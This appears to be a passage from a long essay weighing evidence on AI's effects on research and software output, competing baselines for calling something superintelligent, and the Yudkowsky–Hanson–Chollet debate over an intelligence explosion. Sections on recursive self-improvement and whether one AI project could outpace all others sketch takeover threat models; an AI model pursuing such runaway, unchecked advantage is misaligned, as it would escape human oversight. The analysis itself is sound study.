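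The evidence that science as a whole has narrowed is weaker than the paper's title suggests. AI papers made up only 0.75 percent of the total, and the main comparison is between AI papers and other papers, rather than between science with AI and science without it. AI papers could cover a narrow range of topics and still add to the range that everyone else covers. They would narrow science only if they drew people or money away from other subjects. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully identify cause and effect, and most of their data predate the spread of large language models. A narrower focus can also be useful, because more people check each other's results and turn them into practical solutions.

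*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research using AI scored higher on two measures of novelty and received more citations in both the short and long term, although this depended on how scientists used AI. The two studies' findings are compatible, since papers can be more original than average individually but cover fewer subjects together. Neither study measured how much faster civilisation is solving the problems people care about.

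The gains in software are easier to follow because programmers' work leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer wanted to use AI to double each engineer's output within a year. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that other developers normally check before accepting. The monthly average for each active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

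The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. Developers did not undo a larger share of the changes afterwards, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality.

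The company's total output rose even more than each developer's, so the company gained as well as the individuals. The AI tools account for only part of the increase per developer. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimated a gain from the tools of about 1.46 times. They did not measure the value of the additional code, so it is unclear how much better the company became at serving its customers. The company was also an unusually favourable setting for AI, with no limit on what developers could spend on the tools.

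Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work closer to the people who use it. They had data on more than 100,000 developers, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The gains became smaller at each stage between writing code and publishing a finished program:

| Stage | Output with AI tools, relative to without |
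|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Published releases | 1.3 times |

The last figure is not quite comparable with the others. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the most autonomous tools, because these cannot publish software themselves. Without those tools, commits rose by about 140 percent instead of 180, which is still far more than the 30 percent rise in releases.

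Demirer and colleagues then looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. New apps had become more common since mid-2025, especially in the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. A growing share of new apps found almost no users. The apps may have been poor, or people may have needed more time to discover them, and the data cannot show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits could be larger.

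The same technology can look very different depending on how researchers measure it. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), by Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, estimated that AI writes 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States but had increased developers' quarterly output by only 3.6 percent. Someone who counted lines of code would think AI had transformed programming, but might not notice any change if they counted the use of new apps instead.

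## Superintelligent compared with whom?

People who call a machine superhuman often don't say which people it surpasses. A good chess program can beat any human player, but it cannot reliably beat a group of people who run a copy of the same program. Much of the disagreement about whether superintelligence already exists comes from people using different baselines like these.

### From one person to all of humanity

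Five baselines are especially useful. Suppose the task is to predict whether it will rain tomorrow:

1. **An unaided person** has only a body and whatever they have learned. They can look at the sky, and a barometer may do better.
2. **An equipped expert** also has the usual tools of the profession. A forecaster has satellite pictures and computer simulations.
3. **The best team** is the group that currently does the task best, such as the most accurate forecasting centre in the world.
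4. **A whole field** is everyone who has ever worked on the task. To surpass it, a machine has to beat the best method that any of them has found.
5. **Humanity combined with its machines** is everyone, with everything they could use if they tried. They could launch a thousand more weather satellites.

The best result in a field shows what people have done so far, which may be much less than they could do. A machine might solve a problem that had remained unsolved only because few mathematicians were interested in it.

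When the baseline is humanity combined with its machines, it has to exclude the machine being tested. Civilisation can do at least as well as any machine it controls by letting that machine do the job, so a machine counted as part of civilisation could never surpass it. Excluding one machine makes little difference if people have others that are just as good. A program could therefore be far ahead of everyone else while one laboratory kept it secret, then level with them a year later when anyone could use it.

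Writers have mostly compared machines with individuals near the top of the human range. Bostrom (2009), in the short essay *Superintelligence*, used the best human brains. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked AI experts to imagine a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to estimate how likely machines were to greatly surpass "every human in most professions" after that. The median answer was 10 percent within two years and 75 percent within thirty.

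Beating "every human" here means beating each person individually, not humanity as a whole. A machine could design aircraft better than any one engineer at Boeing but still worse than the company does.

Vinding pointed out that "most human professions" also changes meaning over time. Two centuries ago nearly everyone farmed, but only a few percent of people in rich countries do now. As machines take over today's jobs, people will move into work that machines cannot yet do or that customers want a human to do. A machine could therefore meet the standard for the professions of 2016 but not for those of 2050.

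### Bostrom's definitions

Bostrom gave fuller definitions in his 2014 book, which is also called *Superintelligence*. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 5* summarises the three forms he described:

- **Speed superintelligence** can do what a human mind does, but much faster.
- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller intellects that work together. Their combined performance has to be far beyond that of any existing system in many very general domains.
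- **Quality superintelligence** can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, as humans can do things that other animals cannot. It need not be faster or better at the tasks people already do.

These definitions use two different baselines. A system has speed or quality superintelligence if it far surpasses a human mind, but a collective has to far surpass every system that exists now. According to *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), Bostrom accepted governments as possible intelligent systems, so "every system" includes more than individual people and computers. No company or government can meet this standard today, however much it outdoes its members, because it would have to far surpass itself.

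Working faster and adding members to a group help with different tasks. Someone working at ten times their normal speed will find a fact on the internet about ten times as fast, but ten people searching separately will find it only a little sooner than one would. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, because it can do the parts of a task one after another and needs no meetings. But this is true only of thinking, since even a very fast shop assistant can't serve customers in two cities at once.

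Bostrom thought that any of the three forms could eventually produce the others. Engineers at a chip company, for example, work together to build faster machines. He expected digital minds to have a large hardware advantage, with components that run about ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. These figures describe only the components, and earlier computers also had fast components but were not good at most mental tasks.

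The book also contains a graph of a machine's rising intelligence, which the post *Superintelligence 6* describes. The machine passes four marks:

1. The human baseline, which is the ability of an ordinary adult with the information and technology available in developed countries.
2. The crossover, after which most of the machine's improvement comes from its own work rather than from other people's.
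3. The level at which this one system is as capable as all of human civilisation.
4. "Strong superintelligence", which is higher still.

Bostrom therefore distinguished a machine that surpasses one person from one that surpasses everyone, a distinction Vinding thinks many arguments about superintelligence fail to make. But the graph shows only the order of the marks, and gives no evidence about how far apart they are or whether any machine will reach the higher ones.

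The baselines in the graph are also fixed at their 2014 levels. Suppose we could measure civilisation's ability on a single scale, and that it was 100 in 2014 and grew by 3 percent a year. It would be about 143 by 2026, so a machine that scored 120 that year would have surpassed the civilisation of 2014 but not that of 2026. Only the current level matters to the question of who could win a conflict.

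### Does superintelligence already exist?

Vinding's case that superintelligence already exists has four steps:

1. A superintelligence is a system that achieves goals far better than human experts in virtually all areas.
2. People and their technology together form a system.
3. That system achieves goals far better than any expert alone in virtually all areas.
4. So a superintelligence already exists.

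The first step follows Gloor's definitions. The second step is acceptable if the goals belong to the people in the system, since the argument doesn't require civilisation to have goals of its own.

The third step is the most doubtful, because it depends on how much help the expert has. An engineer alone in a forest cannot reach Tokyo by tomorrow, but one with a passport and a credit card can. If the baseline is an expert who can buy things, that expert can already use much of civilisation's ability, so the gap between the expert and civilisation is much smaller.

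Civilisation also has little or no lead over individuals in some areas. The blog post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* reports that Luke Muehlhauser, who used to run MIRI, did not count organisations as potential superintelligences because they are less versatile than people. A superintelligence, in his sense, has to be at least as good as humans at just about every skill they use to achieve their goals. This is a good objection to calling a bank or a car maker superintelligent, since neither can write a good novel. It does not apply to civilisation, which includes all the novelists. But the best novel in the world is mostly the work of one person, so civilisation only equals its best member at writing novels.

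Vinding also argued that superintelligence exists even by the standard of cognitive ability alone, if one treats all the computer systems of 2018 as one system. But a chess program and a tax program in the same office cannot combine their abilities to plan a new business. The argument is stronger now because a single language model can do many different tasks. His examples of what computers could not yet do included having meaningful conversations and learning quickly from a few examples.

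Glen Weyl made a broader claim in a talk at Harvard on 19 November 2025. According to the Harvard Gazette, he said corporations, democracies, religions and cultures are all superintelligent because they "manifest capabilities that humans do not have on their own". One of his examples was Kaizen, a system of continuous improvement that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. Managers could not teach every worker everything about making a car, so they taught each one what seemed most useful to know about the wider process. Workers could then find improvements at their own stage of production.

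Kaizen is good evidence that organisation can make people more capable. But having some ability that individuals lack is a very low standard for superintelligence. Two people can sing in harmony, which one person cannot do alone, but that does not make them superintelligent. Weyl also said that a system's intelligence depends more on monitoring its own functioning and responding to new information by an internal logic than on completing tasks as a human would. A village could meet this standard as well as a large corporation could, so meeting it does not show that either is far more capable than a person.

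### What corporations can and cannot do

Companies are the most commonly cited example of an existing superintelligence, and Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* replies to this example in detail. Arbital was a website for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the AI material. The article accepts that companies far outdo individuals when many people can work on separate parts of a task at once. Boeing, for example, can design a much better passenger aircraft than any of its engineers could alone.

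Other tasks are harder to divide among people. The article gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010. The company could choose its strongest player, but the other employees could not help that player much, so the company would probably have lost to the world champion. Arbital describes business strategy as more like Go than aircraft design. On this view, companies are usually worse at strategy than their cleverest employee, and often worse than their chief executive.

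The evidence for this is weak. One argument is that share prices often fall after a company does something foolish, which suggests investors saw a mistake the company missed. Another is that very few companies use internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on what will happen and the odds combine their knowledge. The article adds that nobody knows of a similar way to combine many people's ideas about what to do. But people notice foolish decisions more easily than sensible ones, and an employee who thinks of a better strategy may not know the legal or financial reasons against it.

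AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* compares companies with Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, which are speed, collective and quality. It argues that companies come closest to the collective form, since they can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. Their size doesn't give them speed, because no number of programmers could write an operating system in one minute. According to AISafety.info, they also lack quality superintelligence, because ten thousand average physicists probably couldn't have invented general relativity in Einstein's place.

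Nobody can test the claim about Einstein, and the history is less clear than the example suggests. He used geometry developed by earlier mathematicians, and his friend Marcel Grossmann helped him learn it. In 1915 David Hilbert was working on the same equations and came close to finding them independently. The field may have needed someone exceptional, but it was probably within a few years of the answer.

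In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. A large company therefore surpassed the best individuals at Go by building a machine that could play it. Companies that use machines can also act much faster than people, as when a bank's software blocks a stolen card within a second.

*Intelligence explosion in organizations* defends the idea that organisations are intelligent, and counts their information technology as part of them. With that technology included, the limits in Arbital's article no longer hold for every task. But a company made up only of people can do each step of a task only as well as its best person for that step. Google exceeded that limit at Go by giving the step to a machine. The example therefore supports the expectation of writers such as Yudkowsky that machines could take organisations well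 beyond what people can do.

### Is the dispute about words?

Whether superintelligence already exists is mostly a question of what the word means. Without using the word, both sides can agree that Boeing builds better aircraft than any engineer could alone, that groups of people don't think faster than their members, and that no machine has yet surpassed all of civilisation. They disagree about which of these facts should determine whether something is called superintelligent.

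People draw substantive conclusions from the answer. For example, someone might argue that because corporations are superintelligent and people have lived with them for centuries, future superintelligences will be manageable too. MIRI compares this reasoning to thinking that exploding stars must be harmless because people have learned to control nuclear weapons. Both release enormous amounts of heat, but precautions that work for nuclear weapons will not work for exploding stars.

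We can learn about machines from corporations only if the two are alike in the relevant ways. Arbital lists several likely differences. A machine might think much faster than people, improve its own basic methods of thinking, and expand one large mind instead of hiring many small ones. It might also make copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. These are predictions, and the AI agents of 2025 often cooperated badly. But if the predictions are right, experience with corporations is a poor guide to what machines will do.

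The same test applies to people who are alarmed by the comparison. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that fears about AI really describe capitalism, since capitalism and the feared AI both relentlessly pursue one goal and ignore everything else people value. Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, accepted the similarity but not Chiang's essay as a whole. He put corporations, future AI systems and evolution in a wider class of "non-human optimizers", whose members can differ enormously in ability and speed. Evolution takes many generations to change a species, so people usually have time to respond.

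AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* asks whether we expect a catastrophe from any organisations that already have the features people fear in AI, and if not, why not. This is a more useful question than whether organisations count as superintelligent. One answer is that every company depends on employees who have their own interests and would refuse to help destroy the world. A machine might not depend on people in this way.

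### Deep Blue and AlphaGo Zero

Chollet argued that one AI could not build an AI greater than itself, just as one person could not, because such achievements take a whole civilisation. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky said that this argument needs the general premise that if civilisation puts a lot of effort into a problem, no single agency can get much further on its own. He called the premise obviously false, because IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997.

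Yudkowsky's other example was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 successor to AlphaGo. People had studied Go for centuries, played many games against one another and written many books about it. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and no human games, played against itself for three days, and surpassed every human player. Yudkowsky asked why a more general machine could not do the same with scientific research or with designing AI. He argued that anyone who thinks these problems are different should explain how.

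Vinding answered such examples when discussing Gloor's account of AlphaZero, a later program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi within 24 hours each. He argued that AlphaZero had not gone from nothing to superhuman ability in a day, because its training used hardware that engineers had developed over decades and an algorithm that many people had worked on for years.

He also argued that AlphaZero was not a huge improvement on earlier programs. It won 28 and drew 72 of 100 chess games against the program Stockfish, though one of Stockfish's developers noted that his program was a year old and was not running on the best hardware for it. AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games of Go against an earlier DeepMind program. Against a leading shogi program it won 90, lost 8 and drew 2. By the usual formula for chess ratings, these results imply modest leads of about 100 points in chess and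 70 in Go, but a large lead of about 400 in shogi.

Vinding and Yudkowsky used different baselines. Vinding compared a new machine with the best earlier machines and saw one more step in a long series. Yudkowsky compared a machine with human players and saw it pass them in three days. Both descriptions fit the results.

Yudkowsky's premise is also ambiguous, because of the words "on its own". It could mean either of two things:

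- No single system can get further than civilisation if it has to start from nothing.
- No single system can get further than people have, even if it starts with the hardware and knowledge that civilisation has already produced.

IBM's engineers built Deep Blue, and a chess grandmaster helped them prepare it, so it refutes only the claim about systems that start with civilisation's help. It does not bear on the claim about starting from nothing, which Vinding's answer supports. Which claim matters depends on the question. Any future AI will start with what people have already built, so Chollet cannot rule out rapid progress by pointing out that civilisation built it. But a machine that still needed people to supply new chips and electricity would not have become independent of them just by surpassing them at a task.

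Yudkowsky's challenge to explain what makes other problems different also has an answer. In Go, a computer can easily play millions of games against itself, and the rules determine who has won. A machine cannot learn this way whether a new drug is safe, because someone has to give the drug to patients and wait. Designing AI falls between the two. A computer can run the experiments, but large ones take a lot of time and computing power, and it is not always obvious which of two systems is better.

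### Recent results by baseline

Tests of AI systems also use different baselines, so their results can be hard to compare. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compares them with skilled individuals. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the time horizon. METR first records how long people take to do various tasks in research and software engineering. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes about half the time, not how long the model itself works.

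According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks. The tasks are self-contained, and the professionals know the subject but not the particular task. METR (2026) noted that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster. If METR timed people who took half as long, a model's time horizon would fall from 16 hours to 8, although the model would be no worse. Someone who already knew the program they were changing might be faster still.

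In the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, the human baseline is a team of three students who share one computer and have five hours to solve the problems. In 2025 the best team solved 11 of the 12 problems, and OpenAI reported that its system had solved all 12 under the same time limit. These were the best student teams, but experienced professionals might have done better. The system also wasn't limited to one ordinary computer, as each team was.

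For a whole field, the baseline is the best solution anyone has found. In 2025 Google DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and improve programs, on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. The company reported that AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution for about 75 percent of them and beat it for about 20 percent.

| Baseline | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled individuals | METR's time horizon | At least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) |
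| Best student team | Programming contest finals (2025) | 12 problems solved by OpenAI's system, 11 by the best team |
| Best result in a field | AlphaEvolve on open mathematical problems (2025) | Improved on the best known solution for about 20% |

The 16-hour figure is a lower limit, because METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer. The other results cover narrow kinds of work. A system may surpass a whole field on one problem and still be worse than an ordinary employee at organising a meeting, so none of these results shows that a machine is superintelligent. None of the tests compares a machine with humanity together with all its other machines.

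The systems in the table also depend on the people they are compared with. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including textbooks, research papers and computer programs. When such a model improves on the best known solution to a problem, it builds on what people in the field have written. Human mathematicians do the same, so the achievement still counts, but it doesn't show that the model could have succeeded without the field's earlier work.

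It can be hard to tell whether a machine has gone beyond what experts in a field have already done. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, replied that he had marked them as open only because he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the answers in papers that mathematicians had published earlier.

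## Civilisation already improves itself: does that rule out an explosion?

I. J. Good expected an intelligence explosion once machines became better than people at designing machines. But groups of people already use machines to design modern machines, and this combined system has been improving itself for a long time. Some writers conclude that machines that design machines will continue this process, which has changed the world without an intelligence explosion.

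### The argument from precedent

Ramez Naam argued in 2010, in a passage that Vinding quotes, that self-improvement does not always lead to runaway growth, because negative feedback also acts on a growing system. His main example was the chip maker Intel. Large teams of people and computers design its next processors, and the new chips make the teams' computers faster, so they can run more detailed simulations and leave more of the work to design software. But Intel's growth had slowed in percentage terms, and so had Google's.

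Vinding extended the example to technology in general. Design teams in nearly every field depend on computer programs for calculations that no human could do, so superhuman abilities already help build the next superhuman abilities. He added that even a company like Intel is a tiny part of the world economy and depends entirely on the rest of it.

In a 2017 essay, which MIRI's reply quotes passage by passage, François Chollet made the broader claim that most systems improve themselves. Better factory robots can build better robots, larger empires can conquer more land, and richer investors can invest more. None of them grows without limit, because some other part of the system holds it back or rivals react against it. Chollet thought that human problem-solving ability lies mostly in shared tools, and that "the recursive loop has been in action for a long time". He thought better brains would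 not change the nature of this process, just as earlier inventions had not.

The argument has five steps:

1. People and machines together build better machines.
2. This combined system has long used its products to improve itself.
3. It has not exploded.
4. Machines that design machines would continue the same process.
5. So they will not cause an explosion.

Intel's slowing growth is weak support for step 3. A company's sales can slow because it already has most of the customers it can get, even if its engineers are improving the product as quickly as ever. The number of transistors on a chip is closer to what Intel's loop improves. It grew exponentially for decades, which is neither a slowdown nor an explosion.

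### Using a computer and running on one

Yudkowsky's main objection is to step 4. He accepted that the world is full of self-improving systems if the term covers any positive feedback loop, but pointed out that a nuclear weapon also contains one. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms, so fast that the result is nothing like an investor's growing savings. Predicting what a loop will do requires knowing how strong it is and how fast it runs.

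Yudkowsky had already suggested a way to test this in his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The test is to change a system's output and see how much its rate of progress changes.

He illustrated it with a man who earns $100,000 a year and buys a bond that pays $500 a year. The man has used his earnings to raise his earnings, but only once. His total earnings grow in a straight line if he spends the $500 each year, but if he reinvests it, every extra dollar raises his future income and his wealth grows exponentially.

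Yudkowsky then applied the test to Intel. He imagined its engineers in 2008 having to use computers from 1998, or receiving sealed computers from 2018. Taking 18 months as the usual time for computing power to double, he guessed that the older computers would lengthen it to 19 months and the newer ones would shorten it to 17. If so, Intel's engineers are like the man with one bond. Yudkowsky did not work at Intel and invited anyone who did to correct him. Chip designers run very demanding software, so ten-year-old computers might have slowed them more than he thought.

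Next he imagined that the engineers were themselves software, running on the chips they designed. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers now think twice as fast, so the next 18 months of work takes them only 9 months by the calendar, and the one after that 4.5. The total is

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + …

which never exceeds 36 months, however many doublings there are.

In Yudkowsky's equations, t is calendar time, y is the time the engineers experience, and s is the speed of the chips. For human engineers, y and t are the same, so s = e^t, which is ordinary exponential growth. For engineers who run on the chips, y increases at the speed of the chips:

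dy/dt = e^y, so y = −ln(C − t)

where C is a constant that depends on the starting point. As t approaches C, y grows without limit. Yudkowsky did not think this could really happen, since physics limits how much any computer can do. His point was that the same research, done by faster and faster researchers, gives a completely different curve. The loop also passes his test, because chips from six doublings ahead would make these engineers work 64 times as fast.

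Hanson objected that the model was "extremely stark" and left out things that even simple models of economic growth include. Yudkowsky had assumed, for example, that the engineers would have robots fast enough to keep up with them, and he agreed that otherwise progress would slow to the robots' pace. So the thought experiment shows that step 4 can fail, but not that real machines would improve in this way.

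AI companies are now somewhere between Intel's engineers and the imaginary ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company delegating a growing share of AI development to its own AI systems, and presents data to show that this is speeding up the work. It also states that AI cannot yet design and develop its successor without people, and that reaching that point is "not inevitable". Applying Yudkowsky's test would require measuring how much the company's progress slows when its researchers lose their AI tools, and how much it speeds up when the tools improve.

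### The part that never changed

Yudkowsky gave a deeper reason for doubting the precedent. People have improved their tools, methods and institutions, but they have not redesigned the brain that does much of the improving. Writing and science changed how people use their brains and greatly sped up progress, but they had only a shallow effect on the brain itself. He compared history to a search in which someone jumps from island to island, finding better islands but never getting better legs. An AI that could rewrite its own code would be improving its equivalent of the brain.

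Hanson replied that this was Yudkowsky's own untested theory, whereas economists had long studied which innovations raise growth rates. Chollet would object that the brain is only one part of the system that does the improving, so a better brain would leave most of that system unchanged.

Much depends on how far human thinking limits progress today. Chollet wrote that brains were "never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky guessed that progress might be 50 times as fast if AI researchers could think 1,000 times as fast, with computers to work on but no new experiments in physics or biology. He thought that giving today's researchers computers 1,000 times as fast would speed them up by a factor of 5 at most.

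These figures are guesses, but Chollet's claim is harder to defend than Vinding's, because it implies that much faster thinking would make almost no difference. Vinding questioned only whether human engineers are by far the main bottleneck, and he could be right even if faster researchers would help a great deal.

### Linear or exponential?

Chollet also argued that civilisation's self-improvement has led only to linear progress, with about the same amount added each decade. Yudkowsky replied that a graph of world output refutes this on almost any timescale. World output has grown at least exponentially, so each decade has usually added more than the one before.

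The two men were measuring different things. Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, was concerned with how much people understand. He rejected counts of papers and patents because they mostly reflect how many people work in a field. Going by the importance of discoveries instead, he judged that physics advanced no more from 1940 to 1990 than in the previous fifty years, although the number of scientists had been growing about tenfold every fifty years. In a later interview, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he cited work by the physicist Michael Nielsen, who had asked experts to rate the significance of major discoveries. The amount of significance per decade had stayed roughly flat.

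Yudkowsky broadly agreed that science had advanced linearly in recent history. He blamed human bureaucracy and did not expect a unified machine to have the same problem. The computer scientist Boaz Barak liked parts of Chollet's 2017 essay but disagreed that progress had been linear. He thought science had been accelerating because scientists use its results to make further discoveries. For example, quantum physics helps engineers build computers, which physicists then use for simulations.

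Experts' ratings of discoveries can stay flat while what people can do grows exponentially. Suppose each decade brings one great discovery, and each makes people 20 percent more productive. Experts would have good reason to rate the discoveries as equally significant, so a graph of their ratings would be flat. But output would rise from 100 to 120, 144 and 173. Chollet's ratings and Yudkowsky's graph may therefore describe the same history.

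Chollet argued that the curve is flat because each field gets harder as people make the easy discoveries. He tested this in a simulation of a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and a random difficulty. Researchers arrive one at a time. Each has the same amount of effort available and, within that limit, chooses the discoveries with the greatest total importance. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher scored 801, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet described this as an exponential decline, so a field would need exponentially more researchers to progress at a steady rate.

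His figures do not fit an exponential decline, in which each score would be the same fraction of the one before. The second score is 39 percent of the first, but the third is 79 percent of the second. The running totals of 801, 1,111 and 1,357 grow roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of researchers, so four times as many researchers would achieve about twice as much. If the number of researchers kept doubling, progress would also grow exponentially, at half the rate, until the field began to run out of discoveries.

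Chollet also modelled an AI that studies AI. Each discovery helps it make the next one sooner, but the next one is less important by a fixed factor. If each discovery is half as important as the last, their total importance can never reach twice that of the first, however quickly the AI makes them. Chollet has therefore assumed the stagnation he predicts. He accepted that progress might be exponential for a while if enough big discoveries remained, and in the interview he called his view an intuition rather than a proof.

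Chollet's explanation is also less reassuring about machines than he suggests. If progress has been linear because the number of researchers grew only fast enough to make up for harder problems, a much faster increase in researchers could speed up progress. Software that does research could be copied in minutes, whereas a scientist takes decades to raise and train. Chollet wrote that an AI might do better than linear progress if its computing resources grew fast enough.

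An explosion requires the growth rate itself to rise sharply, so even if Yudkowsky is right about exponential growth, that growth is not an explosion. An economy that grows by a constant 3 percent a year keeps doubling about every 23 years.

### Has the economy exploded before?

Hanson argued that growth rates have risen sharply at least twice since our ancestors began to forage. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. He found that history fits a series of periods, or growth modes, with steady exponential growth in each and a much higher rate in the next. His approximate figures are:

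| Growth mode | Began | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 2 million years ago | 250,000 years |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 900 years |
| Industry | 200 years ago | 15 years |

The change to industry may not be complete. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson estimated that the industrial economy was slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he suggested that machine intelligence might begin another growth mode. According to an extract published by Econlib (2008), a change like the last two would make growth 60 to 250 times as fast, and the economy would double in between a week and a month. (He seems to have started from the six-year doubling time, since six years divided by 60 is about five weeks, and divided by 250 is about nine days.) In *Flexible Law Wins*, he noted that the earlier changes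 took about a quarter of the previous doubling time. With today's doubling time of 15 years, the next change might take about five years.

Hanson proposed a cause in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*. Factories can often make enough machines to double their capital within a few weeks or months, but extra machines are of little use without workers to operate them, and the number of workers grows slowly. A bakery with twice as many ovens and the same number of bakers won't sell twice as much bread. If factories could make substitutes for nearly all workers, ovens and bakers could double together, even if no substitute were more intelligent than a person. Hanson wrote that, in standard growth theory, the whole economy might then double every month or so.

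These predictions are based on very little evidence. A series of three modes contains only two transitions, and in *Testing My Growth Model* Hanson called the data on foraging and early farming "pretty poor". In 2000 he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. During the debate he estimated a 25% to 50% chance that the series would not continue roughly as before.

Yudkowsky criticised the method because it gives the same forecast whatever the next big invention is. He could believe that a series of drugs, each raising people's IQ by five points, would start the economy doubling every seven years or so. He expected an AI that rewrote its own code to have a much larger effect. Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, depended on human engineers who always thought at the same speed, so he did not trust it to hold for engineers who think a million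 times faster. He thought his own account could support only loose predictions, such as that progress would speed up.

Other researchers see one long acceleration instead of separate modes. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, described the growth of the human economy as super-exponential, because on average the economy has doubled faster as it got bigger. The post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling has taken since the year 0. The first took 1,000 years and the next about 600, then 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. But the doubling that ended in 1995 took 20 years, and the next was taking longer still.

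The acceleration has stopped, at least for now. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* says one likely reason is that people have fewer children once their countries become rich. It adds that this might matter less if machines could replace human workers, and finds it unclear whether the long acceleration or the recent slowdown is the better guide to future growth. The early figures are also very uncertain. One contributor to *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had modelled this history in a paper, thought the data were so bad that advanced mathematics might reveal no more than an informal discussion would.

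Despite these problems, the evidence casts doubt on step 3. Even with imprecise data, it is clear that the economy grew far faster in the twentieth century than in the tenth. To a farmer who expected output to double once in 900 years, six doublings within three or four generations would have looked like an explosion. The precedent supports Naam and Vinding only if one starts counting after industrial growth had begun.

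This does not make another explosion likely. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that defenders of the hypothesis rely on growth assumptions they have not supported well enough. He disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Past changes in economic growth are poor evidence for that claim, because farmers and factory workers were not much more intelligent than foragers.

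### One project or the whole economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky both took the possibility of very rapid change seriously. They disagreed mainly about whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1 percent, and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10 percent.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools in secret, using each version to build the next. Once its costs are low enough, it plans to enter and dominate most industries. He thought the closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people should use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public its first computer mouse, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. Few teams have had such a head start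 with such an important technology. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his tools had not made his team radically better even at improving tools.

Hanson's explanation was that useful tools require thousands of small insights, which a large community of builders and users gradually collects. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools made his engineers only slightly faster, and that a loop this weak is poor evidence about a machine with a strong one. His case is therefore better evidence about small teams of people than about machines that improve themselves.

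They also disagreed about whether AI systems could share what they learn. Yudkowsky argued that two AIs with different designs would in effect store their knowledge in different languages, which would make it hard to trade. One system might then improve without the others benefiting. Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin in many incompatible forms and later settle on common standards. He thought that feeding raw data into the right design would not be enough to create human-level intelligence, because the system would also need much of the knowledge people have built up.

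Later developments give each of them some support. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and rival companies' models have similar designs, which is closer to Hanson's picture. But companies cannot simply combine two separately trained models, and AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games.

According to Hanson, competitors can catch up with a winner more easily when information leaks, when they share common standards and when they need to buy from one another, while secrecy and large differences in resources make catching up harder. He believed that farming and industry had left smaller gaps between winners and losers than earlier breakthroughs, mainly because information leaked more easily. This suggests that whether one AI project can outgrow the rest depends partly on how well it can keep its methods secret, as well as on how good they are.

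### A plural explosion

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas also expect the next leap to involve many minds, but their reason comes from a longer history than Hanson's. Evans and colleagues argue that earlier "intelligence explosions" did not come from better individual brains. Each created a new social unit of thinking:

- Primates became more intelligent as they lived in larger groups.
- Language let people pass on knowledge, so that nobody had to rediscover all of it.
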